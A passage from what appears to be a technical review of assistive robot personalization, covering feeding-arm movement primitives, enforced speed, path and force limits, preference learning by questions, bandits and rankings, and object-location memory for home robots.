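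The language model stayed within the range but chose inconsistent values. When somebody asked the robot to "move a little faster", the model sometimes added 5 degrees per second and sometimes 20. People often did not notice the small changes, and the large ones confused them. Padmanabha and colleagues replaced both numeric ranges with a scale from 0 to 5, which the software converted back into physical units. They report that the adjustments became more consistent. One step equals 16 degrees per second, so consistency may have mattered more to users than small steps.

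They then tested the system with 11 older adults without disabilities, aged 72 to 91. Only six reported success on their first attempt when asked to get one scoop quickly. The speech recognizer garbled some requests, and others lacked the word "quickly". Participants also judged success by eye, and sometimes saw no change when the program was correct or saw a change when it was wrong. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a better model would not make a small speed change easier to see.

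With scoop depth, six participants had trouble getting the amount of food they wanted, mainly because Obi has no camera to tell how much is left. The setting controls only the spoon's path, so the same depth takes a large bite from a full bowl and a small one from a nearly empty bowl. Even so, the median rating for feeling in control was 7 out of 7.

Obi's speed limit applies to its joints, so it does not directly cap the speed of the spoon, which also depends on how far the spoon is from the joint that turns. At an assumed distance of 0.4 m, a joint turning at 80 degrees per second moves the spoon at 0.56 m/s, more than twice the illustrative cap above. Several joints turning together can move it faster still. Users in the study could tell the robot to stop, but the command had to pass through a wake phrase, speech recognition and the language model, which together took a few seconds. A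 spoken stop is therefore useful for pausing a meal but cannot replace a stop button or a force limit.

Obi's paths were fixed in advance, so no request could send the spoon along a new one. The drawback is that the arm delivers food to a preset point, which the researchers had to adjust for some participants. A motion primitive removes this inconvenience by letting the goal move, but a movable goal can also make the movement go wrong.

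### A small change of goal, a large change of path

The original equations multiply the push on each axis by g − y₀, the distance from start to goal along that axis, so the whole movement along it scales with this distance. This is reasonable for a long reach, where a goal twice as far away should produce a movement twice as large. It fails when the distance is small compared with the movement.

Suppose a caregiver demonstrates a feeding movement that ends 2 cm to the right of where it began, swinging the spoon 5 cm to the right on the way to avoid a laptop. Later the user sits differently, and the mouth is 6 cm to the right of the starting point. The sideways distance has tripled, so the swing also triples, to 15 cm. Moving the mouth by 4 cm has therefore moved the middle of the path by 10 cm. The sideways speed triples too, because the duration is unchanged.

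Ginesi and colleagues describe two related failures. If the start and goal coincide on an axis, the factor is zero and the push vanishes. If the goal moves to the other side of the start, the movement is mirrored. In the example, the spoon would then swing toward whatever is on the user's left. Wong and colleagues use the same factor in their system and assume that the start and end of the demonstration differ on every axis. In feeding, the height difference between bowl and mouth is large, but the sideways difference can be close to zero because people usually eat from a bowl in front of them.

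Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, trace the usual remedy to work from 2008 and 2009. It removes the factor from the push:

τ·v̇ = K(g − y) − D·v − K(g − y₀)·x + K·f(x)

The added term cancels the spring's pull at the start, when x = 1, and fades with the phase, so the arm does not jerk toward a distant goal. The learned push now has the same size whatever the goal is. For the example, the equations give these results:

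| Sideways position of the new goal | Largest swing, original equations | Largest swing, factor removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm right | 15 cm right | 5 to 9 cm right |
| Level with the start | None | 3 to 5 cm right |
| 2 cm left | 5 cm left | 1 to 5 cm right |

The last column gives ranges because the result depends on when in the movement the swing reaches its peak.

This version has the opposite weakness. Ginesi and colleagues note that the push ignores the distance between start and goal, so the version does not always carry over to a different scale. An arc demonstrated over 30 cm keeps its height when the reach is only 10 cm. They propose rotating and stretching the whole demonstrated movement to fit the new start and goal. If the reach in the example also goes 30 cm forward, moving the goal sideways from 2 to 6 cm lengthens the straight line from start to goal by only 2%, so the swing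 hardly grows.

But stretching can also exaggerate a movement. *Dynamic via-points and improved spatial generalization for online trajectory planning* (2022) shows that, with this kind of scaling, moving the goal along one axis can enlarge the movement along all axes. The effect is strongest when the movement is much larger than the distance between its start and end. A scooping motion that rises 15 cm but ends 4 cm from its start would rise 30 cm if it ended 8 cm away. The paper's variant, DMP++, leaves the size of the movement unchanged.

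None of these formulations is right for every movement, so the path still needs checking whichever one is used. A goal 6 cm to the right may lie well inside the zone that engineers allow for the mouth, while the 15 cm swing on the way there leaves it. Checking that the setting is within its permitted range would not catch this. However, a dynamic movement primitive always gives the same path for the same inputs, so the software can compute the path before the arm moves. At steps of 10 ms, a 3 s reach has about 300 positions, and the software can compare each with the allowed zone and the speed cap. It should do this for the whole arm, because a seven-jointed arm can hold the spoon in the same place with its elbow in different positions. If the goal follows the user's mouth during the movement, the software has to repeat the check whenever the goal changes.

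### Moving the path through a chosen point

Sometimes a user wants to keep the goal of a movement but change its path. Somebody watching television may want the spoon to rise later so that it doesn't block their view. One way to make this change is to add a via-point, a position that the path must pass through or close to at a given moment. DMP++ supports via-points, but the best-known way to add them is with probabilistic movement primitives.

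A probabilistic movement primitive learns from several demonstrations and stores both their average and how they varied. It writes each position as a weighted sum of fixed curves, y(t) = φ(t)·w, and treats the weights w as random numbers with a normal distribution. This gives an average position m(t) for every moment and a covariance c(t, t*), which measures how strongly the positions at two moments varied together. If the user wants the path to pass through y* at time t*, the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution gives the new average path:

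m_new(t) = m(t) + [c(t, t*) / (c(t*, t*) + r)] · (y* − m(t*))

The number r says how exactly the path must meet the via-point, and smaller values make it pass closer.

Suppose the spoon is on average 20 cm above the table halfway through the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The user asks for 28 cm, and r is 1 cm². The variance at that moment is 16 cm², so the path rises by 16/17 of the requested 8 cm, to 27.5 cm. At a later moment, where the covariance with the halfway height is 8 cm², the path rises by 3.8 cm. Near the mouth, the covariance is close to zero because the demonstrations all ended at nearly the same point, so the path hardly changes. The adjustment thus follows how the person's own movements varied, and the spoon still reaches the mouth.

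The formula would also accept a height of 60 cm, although no demonstration came near it. The stored variation can provide a sensible range for the setting, such as two standard deviations either side of the average, which here is 12 to 28 cm. However, a spread estimated from only four or five demonstrations is rough, and a path within the range may still hit something, so it needs a separate check for obstacles.

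Ginesi and colleagues object that probabilistic methods need several demonstrations and may fail in situations the demonstrations do not cover. They also consider random execution unsuitable for critical uses such as surgery. This last objection is much weaker if the robot always follows the average path, as an assistive arm should. However, the need for more demonstrations is still a burden for a caregiver who has to record them.

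### Primitives with enforced limits

A robot whose planned movement breaks a limit can refuse to move, slow down or take another path. Slowing down is the easiest to combine with settings that engineers have already tested. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRA*, store a movement as a sum of sine and cosine waves and separate its shape from its timing. If q(p) is the position of a joint at phase p, and the phase advances at a constant rate r, the joint's speed is q′(p)·r and its acceleration is q″(p)·r². The highest permitted rate is therefore the smallest value, over the whole movement and all joints, of

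v_max / |q′(p)| and √(a_max / |q″(p)|)

If the requested rate is higher, the software lowers it to this value without changing the path. In tests that included a real Franka Panda arm, Zhang and colleagues report substantially fewer violations of the limits. *Phase-Independent Dynamic Movement Primitives With Applications to Human-Robot Co-manipulation* (2024) separates path and timing in a similar way and searches for the fastest timing within speed and acceleration limits.

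This would have prevented the 0.33 m/s reach in the speed example, given a matching cap on the spoon's speed. The 15 cm swing would have been slower but just as long. Zhang and colleagues' method does not cover collisions, motor torque or contact force.

Shaw and colleagues change the path instead. They describe the safe region with a function h that is positive inside and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and require that

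ḣ ≥ −γh

The closer the path comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. With γ = 2 per second, a spoon 10 cm from an obstacle may approach it at up to 20 cm/s, but at only up to 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away. An optimizer searches for the smallest changes to the primitive's weights that satisfy this condition, and engineers can limit how far the new path deviates from the original. On real robot arms, the method avoided obstacles that weren't in the demonstration.

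The guarantee can fail in practice because the optimizer enforces the condition only at selected points along the path. With 10 points, the path still cut through the obstacle, while 50 points avoided the collision but took longer to compute. The method also changes the learned weights for each new scene, so the resulting movement differs from the one the engineers tested. It may be safer, but a comfortable approach to the mouth may have become awkward.

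A simpler option is to add to the equations a force that pushes the path away from a limit, as *A Reversible Dynamic Movement Primitive formulation* (2020) does for position limits. Engineers have to tune the strength of this force, and it can trap the arm. Shaw and colleagues arranged obstacles in a way that left a primitive with repelling forces stuck before the goal, while their own method reached it.

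Limits can also go into the controller that drives the motors. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) enforces joint position and speed limits while the arm yields to outside forces. However, *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that an arm with limited torque cannot always follow a safe speed command during fast motion, and advises against highly dynamic movements if the controller accepts only speed commands. An arm that brings food to the mouth at 0.25 m/s is much less likely to have this problem than one moving at full speed.

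The primitives described here specify positions, so force needs a separate limit. If something blocks the spoon, a yielding controller presses with a force that grows with the remaining distance to the goal. For example, at a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, if the camera places the goal 1 cm behind the lip, the spoon presses with 2 newtons, twice the force at which the JACO system aborts. This would not violate limits on speed or position, because the spoon has stopped inside the allowed zone. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds limits on contact force into the controller of a soft robot arm.

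Researchers have not yet applied these methods to the assistive tasks that need them most. Wong and colleagues use a compliant controller but describe no enforced limit on the speed, path or contact force of their feeding movement, and the work with enforced limits did not involve feeding people. For a feeding arm, an engineer could already combine a formulation without the distance factor, a check of the computed path, a timing rule like that of Zhang and colleagues, and a force limit in the controller. Each part has worked separately, but the combination would need its own tests, particularly with a user who moves their head after the arm has started.

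## Learning a user's settings from feedback without leaving the limits

A robot can move in many ways within its enforced limits, and the user may dislike most of them. A menu is enough when the user can name the setting and recognize a good value, as with a waiting time. It is less useful for setting how far the arm may intrude into someone's view of the television, because people don't usually think of that as a number. The robot can instead learn such values from answers, failed attempts or rankings. Learning requires trying things the user may not like, so the limits have to hold during learning as well as afterwards.

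### Personal constraints inside fixed ones

In Coloring Between the Lines, the planning method of Silver and colleagues, the software turns each request into a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a list of unknowns and a list of conditions on them. For a bite of food, the unknowns include where the plate stands, the arm's seven joint angles above it, the dip, and the signal that starts the transfer. A plan v gives every unknown a value. It is acceptable if

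c(v) = true for every fixed condition c in C, and p(v) = true for every personal condition p in P

Many plans usually meet all the fixed conditions, and the software uses the personal conditions to choose among them. It searches by randomly changing a few values at a time until every condition is met.

To check the condition on the user's view, the software simulates the arm at the planned joint angles and computes an occlusion score, which measures how much of the view the arm would block. The plan meets the condition if the score is at or below the user's threshold, a number between 0 and 1. To learn the threshold, the robot sometimes asks whether the arm is in the way and stores the answer with the arm's position. The software keeps a probability for each possible threshold and plans with the most likely one.

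The robot sometimes asks which sauce the user would like with the food on the plate, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, condenses the answers into a text summary of preferred dips. When the robot plans a later bite, the model uses the summary to predict whether the user would enjoy a given dip with that food. Learning a condition has an advantage over memorizing a successful plan, because a plate position that suited the user yesterday may be impossible after someone moves the table.

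### Trying the most informative plan

A robot that always follows its current beliefs may never discover that they are wrong. When Silver and colleagues let it explore, it therefore picks the plan whose outcome it is least sure about:

maximize the average of H(pⱼ(v)) over the personal conditions j, subject to c(v) = true for every c in C

Here pⱼ(v) is the estimated probability that plan v satisfies condition j, and H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the entropy. Its maximum is 1 bit, when p is one half.

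Suppose a user has accepted an arm position with an occlusion score of 0.3 and rejected one with 0.7, and the highest score they would accept is equally likely to be anywhere in between. They would accept a position scoring 0.35 with probability 0.875, so their answer would give only 0.54 bits of information on average. Testing a position scoring 0.5 would give a full bit and halve the remaining range. Testing the midpoint four times would narrow the range from 0.4 to 0.025, but each test would have an even chance of annoying the user.

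For text conditions, the probability has to come from the language model. When the developers asked it to answer true or false, it almost always gave one answer a probability near 1, even when that answer was wrong. They got more useful estimates by asking for a rating from 0 to 10 and averaging over the ratings the model might give.

Exploration suspends the personal conditions, so engineers should use them only for requirements that are safe to break. In one simulation, a robot hands books to a person in bed, and the person's reach is a personal condition. The robot may therefore choose a handover point that it estimates is probably out of reach, and the simulated person replies that they can't get there. This is harmless with a book. But if the minimum distance between fork and mouth were a personal condition, exploration could bring the fork too close to the user's face, so that distance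 belongs in C.

Safety still depends on programmers writing C correctly, and Silver and colleagues concede that engineers need better ways to verify it. Exploration makes an omission from C more serious, because the robot deliberately tries plans that are not already known to be acceptable.

### Evidence from simulations, a website and one robot

Silver and colleagues compared Coloring Between the Lines with four alternatives in simulated cooking, cleaning and book-fetching, running each ten times with different random seeds. One alternative never learned, one ignored the user's personal conditions while exploring, one always followed its current beliefs about them, and one switched at random between those last two approaches. Coloring Between the Lines learned faster and satisfied the simulated users better in all three environments. The robot that always followed its beliefs kept to the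 first book and handover point that had worked. The runs lasted 5,000 or 10,000 actions, but in two environments an action is a tiny movement of the arm or base, so these counts do not measure how many questions a real person would have to answer.

In a web study, sixty people each planned five meals with different foods, tables and company. Before each meal, they chose between the method's proposals and those of a version that did not learn but had a language model's general knowledge of which settings suit which meals. They then gave their preferred dip, signal and amount of robot speech, and judged from pictures whether the arm would block their view. Participants significantly preferred the personalized proposals at every meal after the first. They reported spending about 15 minutes in all, or three minutes a meal.

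The 60 participants produced 29 different sequences of dip choices, so there was a real need for personalization. However, 47 of the participants had never been fed by someone else as adults, and judging a picture is easier than judging a robot arm beside one's head. The preference did not grow steadily from meal to meal, even though the predictions became more accurate. Silver and colleagues suspect that people cared more about some meals than others.

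The only test on a real robot was a demonstration with one person, who completed four meals on the website and ate the fifth with a Kinova arm. The robot moved the plate to keep the view clear and chose ketchup. When a drink appeared on the table, the robot applied the same occlusion threshold to drinking and moved both the plate and the drink. This shows that a learned condition can carry over to a new task, but not how often it does.

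People's preferences also change. In another cooking simulation, the user's preferences for the amount and temperature of each ingredient shifted every 3,000 steps. A robot that kept all its old data got worse after each shift, while one that erased its data at each shift recovered quickly. Erasing at fixed intervals also worked, though less steadily. In a home, a "my preferences have changed" button would be an easy way to trigger the erasure.

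### Learning which fork movement works

Sometimes the robot can detect for itself whether an action worked. In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon, Meng and colleagues (2019) used a contextual bandit to teach a JACO arm to pick up unfamiliar foods. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly observes the situation, picks one of a few fixed actions, and learns only whether that action worked. The arm had six actions, each combining one of three fork tilts with one of two rotations. Banana slices need a tilted fork to keep them from slipping off, while carrots need the tines across their length.

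A network trained on earlier pickups turned the camera image into 2,048 numbers, x. The developers froze all of the network except its last layer, which estimates the success of each action a. After every attempt, the software updated the estimate for the action it had tried. One version, called LinUCB, picks the action with the highest value of

wₐ·x + α·√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated success rate, where wₐ is the layer's weights for that action. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the robot has rarely tried the action on similar-looking food. Aₐ summarizes the images on which the robot has tried the action, and α scales the bonus.

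The network weights wₐ only choose among six movements that engineers can test in advance, so they behave like a setting with six permitted values. Under a strict definition, though, adjusting them is still fine-tuning.

The algorithms failed up to about ten times on each new food before they consistently chose a suitable action, even when the network had already learned from some 8,000 attempts on 15 other foods. An algorithm without any bonus for uncertainty did particularly badly after this prior training, probably because it first tried the actions that had worked before. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that so many failures may be unacceptable in a single meal, but argue that the robot has to go through them only once per food. That argument is reasonable for a food the user eats every morning, such as bananas, but much less so for a dish eaten twice a year.

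In *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings* (Gordon, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2020), touch reduced the number of failures. The robot also used the forces from the first 50 milliseconds of contact to classify food as soft, medium, hard or hard-skinned, so it could learn something from a failed attempt about the actions it had not tried. Over 64 attempts on eight new foods, it failed 22 times on average, compared with 27.7 without touch. With touch, it failed just under three times per food, which is still about a third of all attempts, and each average comes from only three runs.

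The actions press on the food with up to 10, 20 or 25 newtons, whereas the JACO feeding system aborts at 1 newton near the face. Engineers therefore have to confine these actions to the plate. Learning by trial and error is acceptable there because a wrong choice wastes time and may squash the food.

### Asking instead of failing

The person eating often knows how to pick up a banana. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, added a seventh action, which is to ask the user which of the six to use. The robot asks if

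G > w · (predicted workload)

G is the optimistic estimate of the second-best action's success rate minus the pessimistic estimate of the best action's, and w is the weight given to the user's effort. If the best action has an estimated success rate of 0.60 ± 0.15 and the next 0.50 ± 0.20, then G = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The robot then asks the user when the weighted workload is 0.2 and decides for itself when it is 0.3.

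To predict workload, the team sent people questions online while they did other tasks and asked them to rate the effort. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated such limitations, and 89 people without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.40 for the first two groups combined and 0.36 for the third.

Nineteen people then tried the system with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot mostly asked about the banana and handled the other foods alone. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of the bandit that never asks, and its questions added 47% less workload than asking every time. Only one participant, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, had a mobility limitation. This user found every version easy, perhaps because asking for help was already part of daily life. An average for disabled users would have overestimated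 this user's workload.

The simulations reveal a further risk in predicting burden:

| Data behind the workload prediction | Share of foods the robot asked about | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
| People with limitations, and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |
| Both groups | 67% | 0.50 |
| None (the robot never asks) | 0% | 0.29 |
| None (the robot always asks) | 100% | 0.73 |

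The lower rate of questions leaves users who find questions tiring with nearly as many failed bites as a robot that never asks. Banerjee and colleagues present the lower rate as sensitivity to these users, but a failed bite is a burden too. Users should be able to set w themselves, since some would rather answer a question than have two bites fail.

### Extending a numeric setting step by step

Speed, distance and stiffness can take any value in a range, so the robot cannot try them all. Safe Bayesian optimization searches such ranges with few trials while trying to avoid harmful ones. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, state the problem as

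maximize f(a) subject to gᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every i

where a is the set of values to tune, f measures performance and each gᵢ is a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The algorithm knows none of these functions and can only measure them, with some error, by running the robot. It starts from values that engineers already know to be safe. From the results, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates each function at untried values, together with its uncertainty. The algorithm considers only values whose pessimistic margin is still positive. Among these, it tries the most uncertain one that could either be the best or show that further values are safe.

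A robot carries a mug at 0.10 m/s with the drink staying 30 mm below the rim. Engineers assume that this margin shrinks by at most 400 mm for each extra meter per second, and that measurements are accurate to 5 mm. The margin is then at least 25 mm, so the robot may go 25/400 = 0.0625 m/s faster, up to 0.1625 m/s. If the margin actually shrinks by 300 mm per m/s, the robot measures 11 mm at that speed and may go on to 0.178 m/s. The steps keep shrinking and the search stops just above 0.18 m/s, although the drink would still not spill at 0.20 m/s. If the true rate is 1,000 mm per m/s, however, the first step spills the drink.

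The example depends on a known limit to how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz constant. The usual algorithms, which descend from one called SafeOpt, assume more. They take μ(a) ± β·σ(a) as the range of possible values, where μ is the model's estimate and σ its uncertainty. A common formula for the factor is

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the measurement noise, γ describes how much the algorithm can learn from the trials, and δ is the accepted probability that the range is wrong somewhere. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a technical measure of how complicated the function is. If B is too small, the algorithm may treat a dangerous value as safe. A very large B can prevent it from trying anything new.

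*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms that rely on B cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice, because nobody knows how to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced β with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs only the Lipschitz constant for safety, as in the mug example. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the norm from data with statistical guarantees and tested this on a real inverted pendulum. A Lipschitz constant is easier to reason about than a norm, but somebody still has to justify it for a particular arm and mug.

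Even with correct assumptions, the algorithm finds only the best value it can reach through other safe values. If a slow and a fast speed are both safe but the speeds between them make the arm vibrate, a search that starts at the slow speed never reaches the fast one.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a small flying robot. A wrong assumption is much more dangerous with a robot arm near someone's face, so in assistive robotics the method is probably best used before delivery, with a dummy in the chair, to help engineers find how wide a permitted range can be. Once they have tested the whole range, a simpler method can search within it for the value the user prefers.

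### Ranking movements

People often can't describe a good handover but can say which of several they liked best. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) use such rankings to search a whole collection of movements. Their study used a JACO arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon. From 1,000 sampled handovers, a neural network learned to describe each movement with four numbers, Φ. The researchers model a user's liking for a movement as ω·Φ, where ω is how much each number matters to that person, and assume that people usually but not always rank the movement they like more higher.

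The search builds on an older method, CMA-ES. It draws movements at random around a current best guess, has the user rank them, then shifts the guess toward the ones ranked highest and searches more widely in promising directions. As the guess improves, the movements become so alike that people can hardly rank them. Methods that pick the most informative comparisons show clearly different movements, but these never seem to get better. The new version, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates, sorts them into one group for each movement the user will see, and shows the center of each group.

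In tests with 100 simulated users who each gave 30 rankings, CMA-ES-IG helped most when many numbers described a movement. With 32 numbers, its learned preferences matched the true ones better (0.52, where 1 is a perfect match) than those of the two older methods (0.46 and 0.37). With only four numbers, as in the handover task, choosing the most informative comparisons did better, scoring 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. However, the movements CMA-ES-IG showed during learning were better in every case, which may reasonably matter more to a person who has to sit through them.

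Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then tried all three methods with both the arm and a small robot that makes expressive gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG 5.5 for ease of use, CMA-ES 4.9 and the informative comparisons 5.1. Only CMA-ES-IG's advantage over CMA-ES was significant. Participants also ranked CMA-ES-IG first overall. Because the sample was small, Dennler and colleagues pooled the results from the two robots, so the scores are limited evidence about handovers alone. The participants were university students, and the team did not recruit people with motor impairments.

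The method contains no safety constraints. In the simulated robot tasks, the software replaced each proposed movement with the nearest one from a collection recorded earlier. An assistive arm should do the same, because engineers can check 1,000 stored movements beforehand but not every movement a network might produce between them. The arm can then make only the movements in the collection, which must be successful and varied. Dennler and colleagues describe such movements as costly to gather.

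### Effort, and what happens when nothing fits

No experiment has compared these methods on the same users. Their published tests still give a rough idea of what each demands:

| Method | What the user does | Amount in the tests | If no permitted value suits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues' planner | Answers questions about dips, signals and blocked views | About 3 minutes per meal on a website | Plans without the personal conditions and can say so |
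| Bandit that never asks | Waits while the robot fails | Up to about 10 failures per new food, or about 3 with touch | Keeps trying the same actions |
| Bandit that asks | Names the best action | Mostly one of three foods | The user can only name an action that also fails |
| Safe Bayesian optimization | Rates each trial, if the aim is comfort | Not tested in feeding | Returns the best value it could reach, however poor |
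| CMA-ES-IG | Watches and ranks three movements at a time | 30 rankings per simulated user | Settles on the least disliked movement |

Ranking is probably the most tiring method. Each handover in the study lasted nine seconds, so ranking three handovers 30 times would take 13.5 minutes of watching, plus the time to drag boxes into order with a mouth-operated joystick. Answering a question about ketchup takes a few seconds, but it only helps if engineers have already built a condition for dips. Rankings suit qualities that nobody thought to name, such as how abrupt a handover feels. A menu is quicker than any of these methods for a setting the user can name.

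Among the work covered here, only Silver and colleagues measured what happens when a preference cannot be met. They limited the ingredients in their simulated kitchen so that a meal was always possible but often not the one the user wanted. A robot that insisted on the preferences served a meal in 31% of tasks. One that dropped them when necessary always served a meal but met the preferences in 21% of tasks. Which is better depends on the preference. Most people would rather have the wrong sauce than no lunch, but someone who needs a slow approach to the mouth may prefer that the robot doesn't feed them at all. The robot should therefore ask before it drops a preference, and each personal condition could record the user's answer in advance.

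The other methods need an explicit way to recognize failure. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the robot could switch to another food when the expected success of every action falls below a threshold. A ranking always puts one of the three movements first, even when all three are bad, so the interface needs a "none of these" button. If the user keeps pressing it, more learning will not help, and an engineer has to add a movement or test a wider range.

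## Remembering where objects are kept

To hand someone their mug the way they like, a robot first has to find it. People keep things in different places and move them during the day, so no default tested before delivery suits every home. The robot can look up the mug in its object location memory without being retrained. What an object means to its owner, such as which mug was a present, belongs in a preference note instead.

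Most systems that remember where objects are kept run on mobile home robots with a camera and an arm. A wheelchair-mounted arm could use this kind of memory too, but it would have to store positions relative to the home rather than to the chair, because the chair moves.

### What the robot records about a mug

A depth camera measures the color and distance of every pixel. One neural network outlines the mug in the image. The software uses the outlined pixels, their distance and the camera's position to calculate where the mug is on its map of the home. Another network turns the outlined patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures and phrases with similar meanings. This lets a user ask for "the blue cup" even if no engineer defined that category.

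An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the robot uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Label or embedding | "mug", or a list of numbers | Matching the entry to a request |
| Position | 2.10 m, 0.85 m, 0.92 m on the home's map | Deciding where to drive or look |
| Time last seen | Today, 9:40 | Judging whether the mug is still there |
| Confidence | Detector score of 0.7, seen 12 times | Deciding whether to look again first |
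| Image | The latest picture of that spot | Telling similar objects apart |

*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) organizes the robot's memory by place. Its map divides the home into small cubes called voxels. Each occupied voxel stores its position, an embedding, the number of measurements behind it, the latest image and when that image was taken. *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one entry per object, with its position, linked images and properties the robot discovered by trying, such as a drawer being locked.

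### Merging, deleting and aging entries

When the robot looks at the same place again, DynaMem assigns each new measurement to the nearest voxel and averages the embeddings. If a voxel holds C earlier measurements with embedding f, and n new ones have the average embedding g, the result is

f_new = (C·f + n·g) / (C + n)

The newest image and time replace the old ones. Keeping one entry per object is harder, because the system must distinguish a known mug from another one. MessyMem groups detections that have the same label and lie close together. A rule like this can merge two mugs standing side by side into one entry, or create a second entry for a mug that somebody carried across the room.

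To delete outdated voxels, DynaMem checks whether the camera can now see through them. Let d be the distance from the camera to a stored voxel and D the distance the camera now measures in that direction. The software deletes the voxel if

0 < d < min(2 m, D + ε)

where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose the map has a mug 1.2 m away, and the camera now measures 1.8 m in that direction, the distance to the wall. The mug has gone, so its voxels go too. If the camera measures 0.7 m because a cereal box is in the way, the voxels stay, which is right because the mug may still be behind the box. The 2 m limit is there because distance measurements get noisier further away.

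This rule only works where the robot looks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that moved objects stay at their old positions in DynaMem's map until new observations justify removing them. Old entries should therefore count for less even if nothing has contradicted them. A simple way to do this is to give each object a half-life h, so that the probability that it is still in place after time t is 2^(−t/h). If a phone has a half-life of one hour and was last seen three hours ago, it has a 12.5% chance of still being there. A toothbrush with a half-life of 30 days has a 99.7% chance after the same three hours. These half-lives are illustrative, and a robot would have to estimate them from how often it finds each object moved.

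### How DynaMem and its successors perform

To answer a request, DynaMem converts the words into an embedding and finds the voxel that matches it best. It then runs an object detector on the latest image of that voxel. If the detector does not find the object, DynaMem returns "object not found" and the robot starts exploring, prioritizing places it has not seen for a long time or that resemble the request. While driving, the robot stops about every meter to scan the room and update the map.

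The detector check improves DynaMem's accuracy more than deleting old voxels does. On recorded data from nine changing environments, DynaMem answered 70.6% of location queries correctly. Accuracy fell to 67.8% without the deletion and to 59.2% without the detector. A system that always returns its best match will offer a blue cup when someone asks for a red one. Five people who answered the same queries averaged 81.9%.

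Two later systems address weaknesses in DynaMem. *BINDER* (Cho, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses DynaMem's voxel map but adds a small video model that processes the camera stream while the robot moves, so the robot can notice a banana it passes between scans. *DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects the map when the robot revises its estimate of where it has been, since otherwise every remembered object is slightly out of place. It also uses a multimodal language model to confirm each match, because a search for a hot dog could return a hamburger.

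The teams tested all these systems on real robots that had to fetch an object and put it somewhere else after people had moved things:

| Test | DynaMem | Comparison | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 requests in three rooms | 70% | 30% with a map that never changes | Liu and colleagues |
| 17 requests in two apartments | 53% | None | Liu and colleagues |
| 40 single-object tasks in an office | 60% | 93% with BINDER | Cho and colleagues |
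| 10 three-object tasks in a studio apartment | 30% | 70% with BINDER | Cho and colleagues |
| 10 three-object tasks in a three-room apartment | 50% | 80% with BINDER | Cho and colleagues |
| 80 tasks in four laboratory rooms | 49% | 63% with DREAM | Yan and colleagues |

An updated map clearly helps. With the unchanging map, 16 of the 30 requests failed because the robot could not find an object that had moved, compared with two for DynaMem. The ranking of the newer systems is less certain because each team compared its own system with an older one, and nobody has tested BINDER against DREAM. The home tests were also small, and the 95% confidence intervals for DREAM and DynaMem overlap.

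Even the best of these rates would frustrate someone who depends on the robot, but memory does not cause every failure. Of DynaMem's eight failures in the apartments, only two happened because the robot did not find the object or confused it with another. In the other six, it stopped in a bad position for reaching, failed to pick the object up or put it down wrongly.

### Why old sightings are worth keeping

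A robot can remove a mug from its current map and still keep a dated record that the mug was once on the nightstand. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested how much such a history helps. In their simulated households, one resident falls ill and stays at home for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that is usually in the kitchen tends to be on the bedroom nightstand. The robot can search three rooms per request, and nobody tells it about the illness.

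Under a simple rule that uses no language model, the robot searches the rooms where it has seen an object, starting with the most recent. Across ten households, the first room was right for 82.1% of requests. When the robot instead relied on a language model's nightly summaries of where things were, the figure was 77.0%. Letting the model read the dated sightings raised it to about 85%, which was not reliably better than the simple rule. Adding written summaries to the sightings made no measurable difference.

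The history was most useful when the illness returned. The simple rule's success on objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. With summaries, success fell by 51 points and then 48. After the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness, the simple rule did as badly the second time as the first.

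The comparison across the two illnesses covers three households, each with four to eleven requests on the first day of each illness. The simulated robot also recognized every object in every room it looked at, which no real robot does. But storing the history takes under 75 kilobytes a day, so there is little reason to discard it.

Of 426 summary notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness, none mentioned that anyone was sick. When the researchers told the model about the illness in a separate test, it predicted the right rooms for 47 of 59 requests, but in seven of eight runs it later dropped the illness from its notes. For a user whose condition varies, a "staying in bed today" button would be more dependable, provided the software stores the answer with each day's sightings and no language model can edit it.

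### Choosing the next place to look

A list of rooms gives an order but not how much more likely one place is than another. With probabilities, the robot can also account for its camera sometimes missing objects.

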